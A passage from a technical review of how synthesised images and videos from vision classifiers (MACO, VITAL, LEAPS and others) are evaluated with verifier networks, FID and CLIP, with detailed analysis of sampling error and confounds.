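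For ResMLP, the two methods score about the same on average. With 1,000 images, each average has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of 2.1 points could easily be chance. Most verifiers did better on the Plug-In images, but a few did much better on DeepDream's. In such cases the average can favour the method that did worse with most verifiers. For example, if eight verifiers favour one method by 5 points and two favour the other by 25, the second method wins by one point on average.

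Whether to trust the majority or the mean more depends on which verifiers are in the minority. Verifiers closely related to the inverted network should count for less, since ResNet-18 was also the most lenient verifier for images made from ResNet-50. The Inception Score is higher for Plug-In Inversion on both networks, but it ignores the target class, so it can't resolve the disagreement.

### Optimising only the phase

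Fel and colleagues reported the results of six verifiers separately, which makes such splits visible. They developed their method, MACO, to address a weakness in the older Fourier method of Olah and colleagues, which builds the image from waves of different frequencies and boosts the low ones to suppress noise. On deep networks, the boost isn't enough. Fel and colleagues used the older method to make ten images for each ImageNet class from a ViT, and found that the images' average frequency spectrum had far more high-frequency energy than that of photographs.

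The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ describes each wave by a complex number $re^{i\varphi}$, with magnitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$. MACO holds the magnitudes at their averages over photographs and solves for the phases:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi}))\big)\right],\qquad r=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the logit of the target class, and $\tau$ adds random noise and takes a crop that covers a quarter of the image on average. The optimiser can line up the waves to form an edge or an eye, but it cannot strengthen any of them, so the amount of fine detail stays fixed. Fel and colleagues optimised the phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

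They inverted two transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and a convolutional network, ResNetV2. Their "transferability score" is the verifier score in per cent, measured on 500 images, each made for a single class. In each cell, MACO's score comes first and the Fourier method's second:

| Verifier | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
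| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| ConvNeXt | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |
| Mean of the six | 81 / 40 | 64 / 40 | 91 / 38 |

MACO wins all 18 comparisons, but its margin varies widely. For images made from ViT, it leads by 11 points with MobileNet as the verifier and by 38 with EfficientNet. A study using only one of these verifiers could have reported either margin, depending on which it used.

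The Fourier method's scores depend heavily on the verifier but, oddly, very little on the network under study. Xception recognises 61%, 62% and 64% of the method's images from the three networks, and the mean over all six verifiers also hardly changes. MACO's mean, by contrast, ranges from 64% to 91% across the networks.

### Sampling error with 500 images

The smallest margin in the table is 11 points, for instance 48% against 37% when MobileNet classifies the images from ViT. If the two sets of 500 images are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

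$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.52}{500}+\frac{0.37\times0.63}{500}}\approx0.031$$

or 3.1 percentage points. The observed difference is about 3.5 times as large, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Its size is less certain, because the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 17 points.

The two methods probably targeted the same 500 classes, in which case the samples are paired. Let $b$ be the number of classes for which MobileNet recognises only MACO's image, and $c$ the number for which it recognises only the Fourier image. The standard error is then

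$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

From the scores, $b-c$ is 55, but $b+c$ is unknown. If MobileNet recognised MACO's image for every class where it recognised the Fourier one, $b+c$ is 55 and the standard error is 1.4 points. If it never recognised both images of a class, $b+c$ is 425 and the standard error is 4.1 points. Even in this case, the least favourable to MACO, its lead is 2.7 standard errors.

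All six verifiers classify the same 500 images, so using six does not increase the sample size to 3,000. It does show how much the result depends on the verifier. For ViT, MACO's lead varies by 27 points across verifiers, far more than the sampling error of any single comparison. At this sample size, adding a verifier of a different design would probably be more informative than adding a few hundred images.

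*An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025), which measures how vulnerable classifiers are to privacy attacks, compared 10, 50 and 100 reconstructions per class on the ten-class dataset STL-10 and suggested that smaller samples can give results of similar quality. But for a verifier score near 50%, the standard error would be 5 points with ten reconstructions per class and 1.6 points with a hundred. Ten per class may be enough for a rough estimate, but not for ranking methods that score within a few points of each other.

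### Why FID and the verifiers disagree

For ResNetV2, the six verifiers score MACO's images 33 to 70 points higher than the Fourier method's. FID, which is lower for images more like photographs, is similar for the two methods, at 312.66 for MACO and 318.15 for Fourier. The two measures also rank the inverted networks differently. Among MACO's images, those from ResNetV2 have the highest mean verifier score but the worst FID, compared with 230.68 for FlexiViT and 241.68 for ViT.

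A gap of 5.49 in FID is too small to interpret. Fel and colleagues give MACO's FID on FlexiViT as 230.68 in the main comparison and 211.0 in a separate experiment, so a change of set-up moved it by almost four times that gap. The sample of 500 images is also too small to determine the covariance matrix that FID requires, which usually covers 2,048 activations from a late layer of Inception. The resulting error tends to inflate FID for every method, which makes a modest difference hard to see.

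Even with perfect estimates, the two measures would assess different things. A very strange picture can pass a verifier as long as the target class ranks first, but unnatural colours or repeated motifs worsen FID even when the class is obvious. A clear cartoon of a shark would do well on a verifier and badly on FID. Fel and colleagues also computed FID on the central 299 by 299 pixels of each 512 by 512 image, about a third of its area, and mention no such crop for the verifiers, so the two measures may have used different parts of the pictures.

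Their third measure, the plausibility score, agrees with the verifiers' results. It is the distance between each image and photographs of its own class in the intermediate layers of a network, and lower is better. For ResNetV2, MACO scores 1,248 and the Fourier method scores 1,837.

An experiment on a different kind of image suggests that FID is a more reliable guide when images differ in structure than when they differ only in frequency spectrum. *Naturalness Predicts but Does Not Cause Transferability in Image Encodings* (2026) turns streams of data into pictures and tests how well a simple classifier can distinguish nine families of source using the activations of a fixed vision network. FID and accuracy were weakly correlated (−0.32) when only the spectrum varied, but strongly correlated (−0.89) when the spectrum stayed fixed and the structure varied. This accuracy is not a verifier score,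 so the figures don't carry over directly. However, MACO and the Fourier method differ in both spectrum and structure, so a difference in FID between them may reflect both changes that affect recognition and changes that don't.

Fel and colleagues also removed MACO's components one at a time on FlexiViT. Removing the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised FID from 211.0 to 324.5. The Fourier method scored 312.5 without its own random alterations, so fixing the magnitudes gave no advantage by itself on this measure. They did not repeat the verifier test for these stripped-down versions, so it is unknown whether the six verifiers favour MACO because of the fixed magnitudes, the crops or the combination.

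### Matching the activations of real photographs

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, gives up maximising the target's logit altogether. For each class, the program takes 50 random training photographs, runs them through the network under study and records the activations in several layers. Within each channel it sorts the values from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists over the photographs. It then optimises the synthetic image so that its own sorted activations match:

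$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(z_{(i)}-\bar r_{(i)}\right)^2$$

Here $D$ is the number of positions in the channel, $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest activation of the synthetic image, and $\bar r_{(i)}$ is the average $i$-th smallest activation of the photographs. Suppose a channel has three positions, the synthetic image's activations are 5, 1 and 3, and the photographs' averages are 0, 2 and 7. The formula pairs 1 with 0, 3 with 2 and 5 with 7, so the loss is 2. The loss compares how often high and low values occur, regardless of position. An image that repeats a dog's eye twenty times has too many high values in any channel that responds to eyes, which raises the loss.

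VITAL's full objective adds only total-variation and L2 terms. A high own score is therefore more informative for VITAL than for methods that optimise the classification directly, although the photographs carry information about the target class.

### CLIP as a verifier

The other verifiers in these comparisons are classifiers with the same ImageNet classes as the inverted network, and most learned those classes from the same labelled photographs. Görgün and colleagues added CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. Its image encoder and text encoder each produce a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and texts close together.

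To turn CLIP into a classifier, Görgün and colleagues put each class name into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a …" and averaged the text embeddings into one vector $w_j$ for each class $j$. The predicted class of an image $x$ with embedding $v(x)$ is

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_j\ \frac{v(x)\cdot w_j}{\|v(x)\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

which is the class whose vector points in the direction most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

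They inverted five ImageNet networks and made three images per class with each method, or 3,000 images per setting. The table gives percentages, with the inverted network's own score first and CLIP's top-1 score second. The last column gives CLIP's score on photographs that the inverted network classifies correctly.

| Inverted network | Fourier | MACO | Plug-In | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs |
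|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3 / 6.7 | 29.4 / 12.9 | 100 / 17.5 | 100 / 29.9 | 99.9 / 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 / 2.8 | 66.1 / 7.2 | 100 / 2.0 | – | 99.97 / 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 9.3 | 100 / 11.0 | 100 / 10.0 | 99.9 / 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 / 1.7 | 44.3 / 3.9 | 100 / 15.7 | – | 99.8 / 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 / 10.3 | 24.9 / 17.5 | 100 / 38.5 | – | 89.6 / 56.0 | 65.8 |

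VITAL scores highest on all five networks, and sampling error could not plausibly change that. With 3,000 images, the standard error of its 66.6% score on ResNet-50 is 0.9 points, or up to 1.5 if the three images of a class tend to succeed or fail together. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognises VITAL's images slightly more often than it recognises photographs.

The ranking of the other methods is less stable. Plug-In Inversion beats MACO on four of the networks, but on ConvNeXt it has an own score of 100% and a CLIP score of 2.0%, compared with 7.2% for MACO. The published Plug-In code had no settings for ConvNeXt, which may have worsened its result.

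In the test by Yin and colleagues, four ImageNet classifiers recognised 80% to 94% of the images that DeepInversion made from ResNet-50. CLIP recognised only 29.9% of the images that Görgün and colleagues made with the same method, using settings adapted from the official code. The two tests used different images, so some of the gap may come from the set-up. CLIP's lower accuracy in general explains only a little of it, because CLIP still recognises 69.1% of the photographs.

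Unfamiliar style is unlikely to be the only reason CLIP often fails to recognise DeepInversion's images. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, correctly classifies 64.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 44.2% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. So CLIP loses some accuracy when the style changes, but it still recognises line drawings more often than DeepInversion's full-colour images. However, an optimiser's artefacts may cause errors that pencil lines do not.

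The remaining explanation is that DeepInversion's images contain patterns that networks trained on ImageNet labels have learned to use and CLIP has not. The main reason to include CLIP is that it can expose agreement that comes from shared training. It cannot identify the source of that agreement, because it differs from a ResNet-18 in several ways at once. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a similar warning about accuracy tables that set CLIP beside ResNets, since these compare whole systems that differ in training data and classification method as well as architecture. CLIP's results also depend on the wording of the class names. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and unless the wording distinguishes them, CLIP can misclassify a good image of either.

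### How much the settings matter

Görgün and colleagues also varied the settings of the older methods, and some of these changes affected the scores as much as switching methods did. When they optimised DeepInversion's images from ResNet-50 one at a time instead of in batches of 64, ResNet-50's own score stayed at 100% but CLIP's score fell from 29.9% to 4.7%. This drop moved DeepInversion from above MACO and the Fourier method to below both. Raising MACO's resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels cut its CLIP score from 12.9% to 1.6%, even though Görgün and colleagues found the larger images easier to read.

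A test of VITAL's reference photographs shows that the own score can stay high when the images get worse. Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and then 20 photographs of other classes to the reference set, knowing that this would make the resulting images worse. CLIP's score dropped from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while the own score never fell below 99.8%.

FID also rose with each addition, but in other comparisons FID and the CLIP score give opposite rankings. DeepInversion's images from ResNet-50 have a better FID than VITAL's (35.76 against 58.79) but less than half the CLIP score. This FID uses ResNet-50's own activations, so DeepInversion's penalty improves it directly. When Görgün and colleagues increased VITAL's reference set from 5 photographs to 50, the CLIP score rose from 57.6% to 66.6% while FID worsened from 40.30 to 58.79.

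The choice of network for computing FID can reverse a ranking. For images made from ConvNeXt, MACO beats the Fourier method when ResNet-50 supplies the activations (369.64 against 453.91) but loses when ConvNeXt supplies them (62.55 against 59.60). The main results table in the VITAL paper uses the inverted network's own activations, which accounts for some of its largest gaps. For ConvNeXt, VITAL's FID is about a sixteenth of MACO's with ConvNeXt activations, but only about a quarter with ResNet-50 activations.

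MACO's results are the hardest to reconcile. In the test by Fel and colleagues, six verifiers recognised 82% to 97% of its images from ResNetV2. In the test by Görgün and colleagues, ResNet-50 recognised only 29.4% of the MACO images made from it. CLIP's strictness cannot explain this gap, because ResNet-50's score on its own images doesn't involve CLIP. The studies used different versions of the ResNet, different image sizes and slightly different optimisers. The crops may also play a part, because MACO optimises crops that cover about a quarter of the image and the network can recognise each crop but not the whole, though Fel and colleagues used the same kind of crops and got high scores. Settling the matter would require testing all the verifiers on the same image files. Until then, MACO scores from different papers should not be ranked together.

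### Visualisations without a target class

Verifier scores are of little use in some newer work on visualisation, because it looks at hidden features instead of classes. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) steer an image generator towards features inside DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. These features have no correct names for a verifier to confirm. Zhou and colleagues adjusted three methods (their own, MACO, and DiffExplainer, which steers a generator through text prompts) until all three activated the features about equally. They then compared the images on two automatic measures of picture quality.

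On 100 random features, their method scored highest on both NRQM and QualiCLIP, though its NRQM lead over DiffExplainer was negligible (6.78 against 6.75). DiffExplainer scored well above MACO on NRQM but below it on QualiCLIP (0.33 against 0.42).

The closest thing to a verifier in that study is a panel of four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. Each rater described what a set of four images had in common, and Zhou and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to measure how much the descriptions varied. Their method had the lowest variance, at 0.25, compared with 0.26 for DiffExplainer and 0.29 for MACO. Low variance means the raters saw much the same thing in the images, but they could all have been wrong about what activates the feature.

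Other papers use the older methods only as tools. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) produces short texts that explain a classifier's decisions, such as "vibrant blue plumage", and uses MACO to illustrate the change in activations each text represents. These images show a direction of change rather than a class, so a verifier could at most check whether they contain what the text describes, such as blue feathers.

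## The verifier test on synthesised video

Video classifiers have named classes, usually actions such as "bartending" or "juggling balls", so a verifier can check clips synthesised from them. In *Leaping Into Memories*, Stergiou and Deligiannis (2023) ran this test on 16 networks with their method, LEAPS (Learned Preconscious Synthesis). When they inverted a 3D ResNet-50, the verifier recognised 68.5% of the LEAPS clips and less than 6% of the clips from either of two older methods. The set-up may explain part of that lead. LEAPS uses a real video of the target action, which the older methods do not get, and it uses the verifier itself to shape the clips. The verifier is also closely related to some of the inverted networks.

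All the networks were trained on Kinetics-400, which has about 240,000 training videos and 20,000 validation videos in 400 classes of human action (Feichtenhofer, 2020, *X3D*).

### The four terms of the LEAPS objective

The program starts with eight frames of random noise, each 224 by 224 pixels, and updates the pixels 2,000 times while the inverted network stays fixed. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\hat{x},y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prim}}(\hat{x},v)+r\left(\mathcal{R}_{\text{coh}}(\hat{x})+\mathcal{R}_{\text{feat}}(\hat{x})\right)$$

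where $\hat{x}$ is the synthetic clip, $y$ is the target class, $v$ is a real video of that class and $r$ is a weight. Stergiou and Deligiannis call the real video the stimulus. The first term is the familiar cross-entropy for the target class.

The second term, priming, takes its name from psychology, where a cue makes related memories easier to recall. The program runs the stimulus through the inverted network and averages each channel's activations over all positions and all frames. It does the same with the synthetic clip and penalises the difference in every layer:

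$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prim}}(\hat{x},v)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l\,d\big(\mu(z^l(\hat{x})),\,\mu(z^l(v))\big)$$

Here $z^l$ stands for the activations in layer $l$, $\mu$ for the averaging, and $d$ for a distance between the two lists of averages. The weights $\lambda_l$ fall steadily from the first layer to the last, for example from 1.0 to 0.3 for the 3D ResNet-50. The published formula has the Jaccard vector similarity in place of $d$. This similarity depends on the direction and length of the two vectors, and minimising it would drive the clip away from the stimulus. The formula is probably missing a sign, since Stergiou and Deligiannis list the same quantity among their "distance functions" elsewhere.

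Temporal coherence, the third term, compares the last layer's activations at two moments $t_1$ and $t_2$ of the synthetic clip:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{coh}}=\begin{cases}\|z^L_{t_1}-z^L_{t_2}\|_1 & \text{if the moments are consecutive}\\[2pt] \max\left(0,\ \delta-\|z^L_{t_1}-z^L_{t_2}\|_1\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Any difference between neighbouring moments adds to the loss. Moments further apart add to it only if they differ by less than $\delta$, which Stergiou and Deligiannis set to 1. The clip therefore has to change, but gradually. When they applied the term to every layer instead of the last one, the result was close to a still picture.

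The last term, feature diversity, has the same form as DeepInversion's batch-normalisation penalty, but it uses the activations and stored averages of the verifier, X3D-S, instead of those of the network being inverted. This lets the method work on transformers too. Stergiou and Deligiannis call it a diversity term because a single stimulus shows only one way of tending a bar, and the penalty is meant to add features from other videos. They picked X3D-S because it takes little compute to run and has batch-normalisation layers.

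### Own scores and verifier scores

The table gives the own score first and the verifier score second, both in per cent. The LEAPS rows differ in which extra terms the program used. It presumably used the classification loss in all of them.

| Method | 3D ResNet-50 | X3D-M | Video Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDream | 34.5 / 2.6 | 18.1 / 1.9 | 15.9 / 1.4 |
| Activation maximisation | 41.4 / 5.8 | 33.2 / 5.6 | 25.6 / 2.2 |
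| LEAPS: priming | 67.9 / 53.1 | 73.4 / 59.8 | 71.2 / 57.6 |
| LEAPS: priming, coherence | 70.4 / 55.8 | 78.0 / 65.6 | 74.5 / 63.8 |
| LEAPS: priming, X3D-S statistics | 74.3 / 60.2 | 81.1 / 69.3 | 76.0 / 65.4 |
| LEAPS: all terms | 86.7 / 68.5 | 90.3 / 82.5 | 87.4 / 74.3 |

X3D-M is a larger model from the same family as the verifier, and Video Swin-B is a transformer. *Leaping Into Memories* reports two verifier scores for Swin-B with priming only, 58.6% in the main results table and 57.6% in the ablation table. One is presumably a misprint, but the difference doesn't affect anything below.

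Chance is 0.25% with 400 classes, and even DeepDream's clips score several times that. Sampling error is small. Stergiou and Deligiannis made one LEAPS clip for each validation video, so the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, or at most 2.3 if all the clips of a class succeed or fail together. For each older method, they averaged over ten runs per class.

The older methods' own scores are suspiciously low, given that DeepDream reached 100% on an image classifier. A score of 34.5% suggests that the optimiser had not finished or that the penalties were too strong. Stergiou and Deligiannis tuned LEAPS separately for every network but describe no such tuning for DeepDream or activation maximisation. Better settings would probably have raised both scores.

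Dividing the verifier score by the inverted network's own score roughly corrects for this. For the 3D ResNet-50, the ratio is 0.08 with DeepDream and 0.14 with activation maximisation, compared with 0.78 for LEAPS with priming only. The older methods' clips therefore score low on X3D-S even relative to their scores on the inverted network, so it is unlikely that unfinished optimisation fully explains the gap.

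### X3D-S as both regulariser and verifier

Adding the X3D-S statistics raises the score that X3D-S gives. For the 3D ResNet-50, the verifier score rises from 53.1% to 60.2% when they are added to priming, and from 55.8% to 68.5% when they are added to priming and coherence.

The penalty affects the score indirectly, by removing patterns that produce unusual activations in X3D-S. It cannot push X3D-S towards the answer "bartending", because the stored averages cover all 400 classes together. Some of the removed patterns would produce unusual activations in any network, and removing them makes a better clip. Others may do so only in X3D-S, and removing those improves the score without making the clip clearer to another verifier.

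However, most of the verifier score doesn't depend on the statistics. Priming alone gives 53.1%, about nine times the score of activation maximisation. When Stergiou and Deligiannis restricted priming to the first fifth of the 3D ResNet-50's layers, apparently keeping all the other terms, the verifier score dropped to 4.1%. Without a real video to match in the deeper layers, the X3D-S statistics have very little effect.

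If the statistics mainly adapted the clips to X3D-S, the verifier score should rise more than the own score. Adding the statistics to priming and coherence raised the 3D ResNet-50's own score by 16.3 points and its verifier score by 12.7. The own score also rose more for 10 of the other 11 networks outside the X3D family. Within the family, the verifier score rose more in all three cases. For X3D-M, it rose by 16.9 points and the own score by 12.3.

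The fairest figures for LEAPS are therefore those with priming and coherence but no X3D-S statistics: 55.8%, 65.6% and 63.8% for the three networks in the table. The search for settings tried five values each for the first priming weight, the last priming weight and $r$, or 125 combinations per network. Stergiou and Deligiannis do not state which score they used to choose among them. If it was the verifier score, X3D-S still influenced these clips through the choice of settings.

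### What the real video contributes

Without the X3D-S statistics, LEAPS still has a large advantage over DeepDream and activation maximisation, because it makes each clip using a real video of the target action. The other two methods start from noise and are given only the class.

A program that ignored the inverted network and returned the stimulus unchanged would get a verifier score of up to about 73%. The stimuli come from the Kinetics-400 validation set, on which Feichtenhofer reports 72.9% top-1 accuracy for X3D-S, and PyTorch's *X3D* model listing gives 73.33% for the weights it distributes. Feichtenhofer's figure averages the predictions for ten clips per video, so accuracy on one short clip is probably somewhat lower. Full LEAPS gets 68.5% on the 3D ResNet-50 and 74.3% on Swin-B. Only a score well above 73%, such as the 82.5% for X3D-M, is clearly higher than copying could achieve,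 and even that may only mean that the synthetic clips include fewer hard cases, as with DeepInversion's images.

LEAPS cannot reconstruct the stimulus from the averages in its priming loss, because they discard where in the frame and when in the clip something happens. Stergiou and Deligiannis ran LEAPS several times with the same bartending video and got a visibly different clip each time. They also point to a trumpet stimulus in which more than half of the instrument is hidden, as evidence that the synthesised features belong to the class and do not merely repeat the stimulus.

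One of their examples is harder to reconcile with this. They measured how much each frame differed from the next in a video of aerobics and in its synthetic counterpart, and the fast and slow passages followed a similar pattern in both. They present this as a success in representing motion. But averages over the whole clip don't preserve the order of fast and slow passages, so it is unclear how the synthetic clip reproduced the pattern. With only one example, the match could also be a coincidence.

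The real video matters most in the deeper layers. This table shows own and verifier scores when the program primes only the first part of the network:

| Share of layers primed | 3D ResNet-50 | X3D-M |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.0 / 4.1 | 15.8 / 3.9 |
| 40% | 23.4 / 9.5 | 18.3 / 5.4 |
| 60% | 41.8 / 23.4 | 32.6 / 18.7 |
| 80% | 69.3 / 54.6 | 55.0 / 37.2 |
| 100% | 86.7 / 68.5 | 90.3 / 82.5 |

For X3D-M, priming in the last fifth of the layers raises the verifier score from 37.2% to 82.5%. The architecture may explain this, since an X3D network computes its logits only from its final convolutional activations, averaged over space and time. If the synthetic clip's final activations exactly matched those of the stimulus, it would receive the same logits. Priming in the last layers therefore acts as a second, much more detailed classification loss, with a real video's activations as the target.

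This can count for LEAPS as well as against it. In the deep layers, the program matches only what the inverted network has kept of the stimulus, so a match there does reflect that network. In the early layers, activations follow colours and textures fairly directly, and these can pass from the stimulus to the clip whether or not the network uses them for its decision. The priming weights are also largest in the early layers.

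Another experiment by Stergiou and Deligiannis supports the view that LEAPS's results depend heavily on real footage. They dropped both regularisers and primed the network with up to five stimuli instead of one. With enough stimuli, the own scores became comparable to those of full LEAPS. They did not report verifier scores for this variant, which is a pity, because its optimisation did not involve X3D-S at all.

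### Verifier scores inside and outside the X3D family

As with the fooling images, a verifier may accept more of the clips made from networks related to it. Four of the 16 networks inverted in the LEAPS tests are X3D models (XS, S, M and L). X3D-S is also the verifier, so its two scores are both 87.0% and don't measure transfer. That leaves three relatives of the verifier and 12 other networks.

The networks are closely related. According to Feichtenhofer, X3D-S and X3D-M have the same layers and the same number of weights (3.76 million), and differ only in the number of frames and the resolution of their input. X3D-XS also has 3.76 million weights, and X3D-L has 6.08 million. Each network learned its weights separately, starting from random values.

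The own scores vary between networks, so the fairer comparison is the verifier score divided by the own score, $S_g/S_f$. The table gives the range of this ratio, with the average in brackets:

| Terms used | X3D-XS, M and L | Twelve other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | 0.77–0.82 (0.80) | 0.76–0.81 (0.78) |
| Priming, coherence | 0.82–0.89 (0.85) | 0.76–0.87 (0.84) |
| Priming, X3D-S statistics | 0.83–0.87 (0.85) | 0.81–0.93 (0.87) |
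| All terms | 0.89–0.92 (0.91) | 0.79–0.87 (0.84) |

With all terms, every X3D network has a higher ratio than every other network. With priming alone, the two ranges nearly coincide.

The ratio can overstate the share of the inverted network's hits that X3D-S also recognises, because X3D-S may recognise some clips that the inverted network misses. That share lies between $(S_f+S_g-1)/S_f$ and $S_g/S_f$, which gives 0.81 to 0.91 for X3D-M and 0.64 to 0.79 for the 3D ResNet-50. These intervals do not overlap, so X3D-S must recognise a larger share of X3D-M's hits than of the 3D ResNet-50's. The interval for Swin-B, 0.71 to 0.85, overlaps X3D-M's.

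The X3D networks' advantage seems to depend on using the statistics and the coherence term together. When the program used the statistics without coherence (third row), the other networks had a slightly higher average ratio than the X3D family. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the X3D-S statistics suit clips from X3D networks particularly well. A heavier penalty does not explain the advantage either, since all three X3D networks had $r=0.001$, the lowest value in the search, while the 3D ResNet-50 had 0.0075. Five networks outside the family also had $r=0.001$, and their ratios with all terms lie between 0.84 and 0.86, below the X3D range.

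A sharper sign of the family effect comes from a test of different distance functions for priming. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of the averaged activations and ignores their size, and it gave the worst results on all four networks tested. With the other terms apparently unchanged, these were the scores:

| Inverted network | Usual distance: own / verifier | Ratio | Cosine: own / verifier | Ratio |
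|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3D-M | 90.3 / 82.5 | 0.91 | 78.9 / 70.2 | 0.89 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 86.7 / 68.5 | 0.79 | 72.1 / 46.1 | 0.64 |
| Video Swin-B | 87.4 / 74.3 | 0.85 | 69.2 / 41.4 | 0.60 |
| MViTv2-B | 85.9 / 73.1 | 0.85 | 70.7 / 45.6 | 0.64 |

MViTv2-B is another transformer. When priming gets worse, every network's own score falls, but the ratio falls sharply only for the three networks outside the X3D family. This is possibly because good priming fills the clips with content that any Kinetics classifier recognises, which hides the verifier's bias towards a related network. With worse priming, the verifier's score may depend more on patterns that X3D-M and X3D-S share.

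X3D networks may yield clearer clips, which any verifier would recognise more often, so these results don't prove that X3D-S favours its relatives. X3D-M and X3D-L indeed have the highest own scores of all 16 networks. X3D-XS is a better comparison because it has the same own score with all terms, 86.2%, as the transformer Video Swin-S. X3D-S recognises 76.4% of the clips from X3D-XS and 73.5% of those from Swin-S, but this is a modest difference between a single pair of networks. With X3D-S as the only verifier, there is no way to tell from the data whether it is lenient towards its relatives or their clips are clearer.

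### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The cheapest step needs no new synthesis. Passing the existing LEAPS clips through two or three verifiers from other families, such as Swin and UniFormer, would show whether X3D-M's lead survives. Let $S_g(f)$ be the score that verifier $g$ gives to clips from inverted network $f$, and let $h$ be a verifier unrelated to either inverted network. The family effect is then

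$$F=\big[S_{\text{X3D-S}}(\text{X3D-M})-S_{\text{X3D-S}}(\text{Swin-B})\big]-\big[S_h(\text{X3D-M})-S_h(\text{Swin-B})\big]$$

The second bracket measures how much more easily an unrelated network recognises X3D-M's clips. The remainder, $F$, is the extra score that X3D-S gives to clips from X3D-M, its related network. The clips should come from runs that use only priming and coherence, so that the X3D-S statistics cannot affect the result.

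Testing the effect of the statistics requires new clips. The researcher would invert one network, say Swin-B, once with the statistics of X3D-S and once with those stored in a 3D ResNet-50. X3D-S and a verifier that played no part in making the clips would then score both sets. If X3D-S gives higher scores to the clips made with its own statistics, and by a wider margin than the other verifier does, the extra margin comes from X3D-S both supplying the statistics and scoring the clips.

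For the real video, the most informative variant would use a stimulus from the wrong class, such as a video of bartending when the target is "juggling balls". If independent verifiers classify the synthesised video as "juggling balls", that content came from the inverted network through the classification loss, whereas if they classify it as "bartending", it came from the stimulus through the priming loss. Running priming without the classification loss would show how high a verifier score can get through imitation alone. The verifiers should also score the stimuli themselves, cut to the same eight frames.

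A version of the test with shuffled frames would be worth adding, because a verifier may recognise many Kinetics actions without motion. Feichtenhofer built the X3D family by enlarging a tiny network that takes one frame per clip and already had a top-1 accuracy of 47.75%. A wider version, still with one frame per clip, reached 55.0%. Doubling the length of LEAPS clips from 8 to 16 frames changed the verifier score for the 3D ResNet-50 by only 0.2 points. If shuffling the frames hardly lowers the score, passing the test shows that the video has the right objects and poses, but not that it has the right movement.

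With 2,000 clips per condition, five for each class, the standard error of each score would be about 1.1 points, and that of a double difference like $F$ would be about 2.2 if the four scores were independent. This would be enough to detect an effect of six or seven points, but synthesising the clips would take a long time. Stergiou and Deligiannis list 0.83 seconds for a forward pass and 1.2 seconds for a backward pass through the 3D ResNet-50. If those times are for a single clip, 2,000 updates take 68 minutes per clip, and one condition would occupy one processor for about three months.

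### Later video studies

No published run of such an experiment has turned up. The closest follow-up is *TRANSPORTER* (Stergiou, 2025), by one of the inventors of LEAPS. It adapted LEAPS to VideoLLaMA 3, a model that answers questions about videos in text, and used this version as a baseline for a new method that steers a text-to-video generator. The videos were scored with CLIP, which measures how well a video fits a text and is unrelated to the X3D family. LEAPS scored 16.74, a video version of MACO scored 14.23, and TRANSPORTER scored 35.44. LEAPS still scores higher than another optimisation method under a different scoring model, which is mildly reassuring. But the comparison doesn't include LEAPS variants without the stimulus or the X3D-S statistics. The figures are also CLIP similarity scores, not shares of recognised clips, so they can't be compared with the verifier scores above.

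In *Back to the Feature*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) avoid a second classifier on principle. Their program starts from a real video and searches for a similar one that the classifier assigns to another class, such as the same face looking sad instead of angry. A video generator produces the candidates, and only the classifier under study guides the search. They object to an earlier method for images in which a second, more robust classifier corrects the gradients, because the result then depends on both classifiers. The same objection applies to the X3D-S statistics in LEAPS.

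Wang and colleagues' results also show why video needs some outside check. They compared their method with an ordinary adversarial attack, which adds faint noise to the original video, on a classifier of facial emotions. The attack changed the predicted emotion in 100% of cases, and their method did so in 99%. The attacked videos were much closer to the originals on every measure of similarity, although the changes were meaningless to a person. They conclude that the field still lacks a fair numerical measure. The comparison did not include a second classifier, which might well have distinguished the two methods.

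Videos synthesised for an action classifier's "kicking" class repeatedly showed a person stepping backwards, with no kick. In many of the training videos for that class, one person kicks and another backs away, and the classifier had learned to detect the backing away. A verifier that recognised kicking correctly would reject the synthesised videos, even though they exposed a real fault in the classifier.

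## What a pass or a failure says about the inverted network

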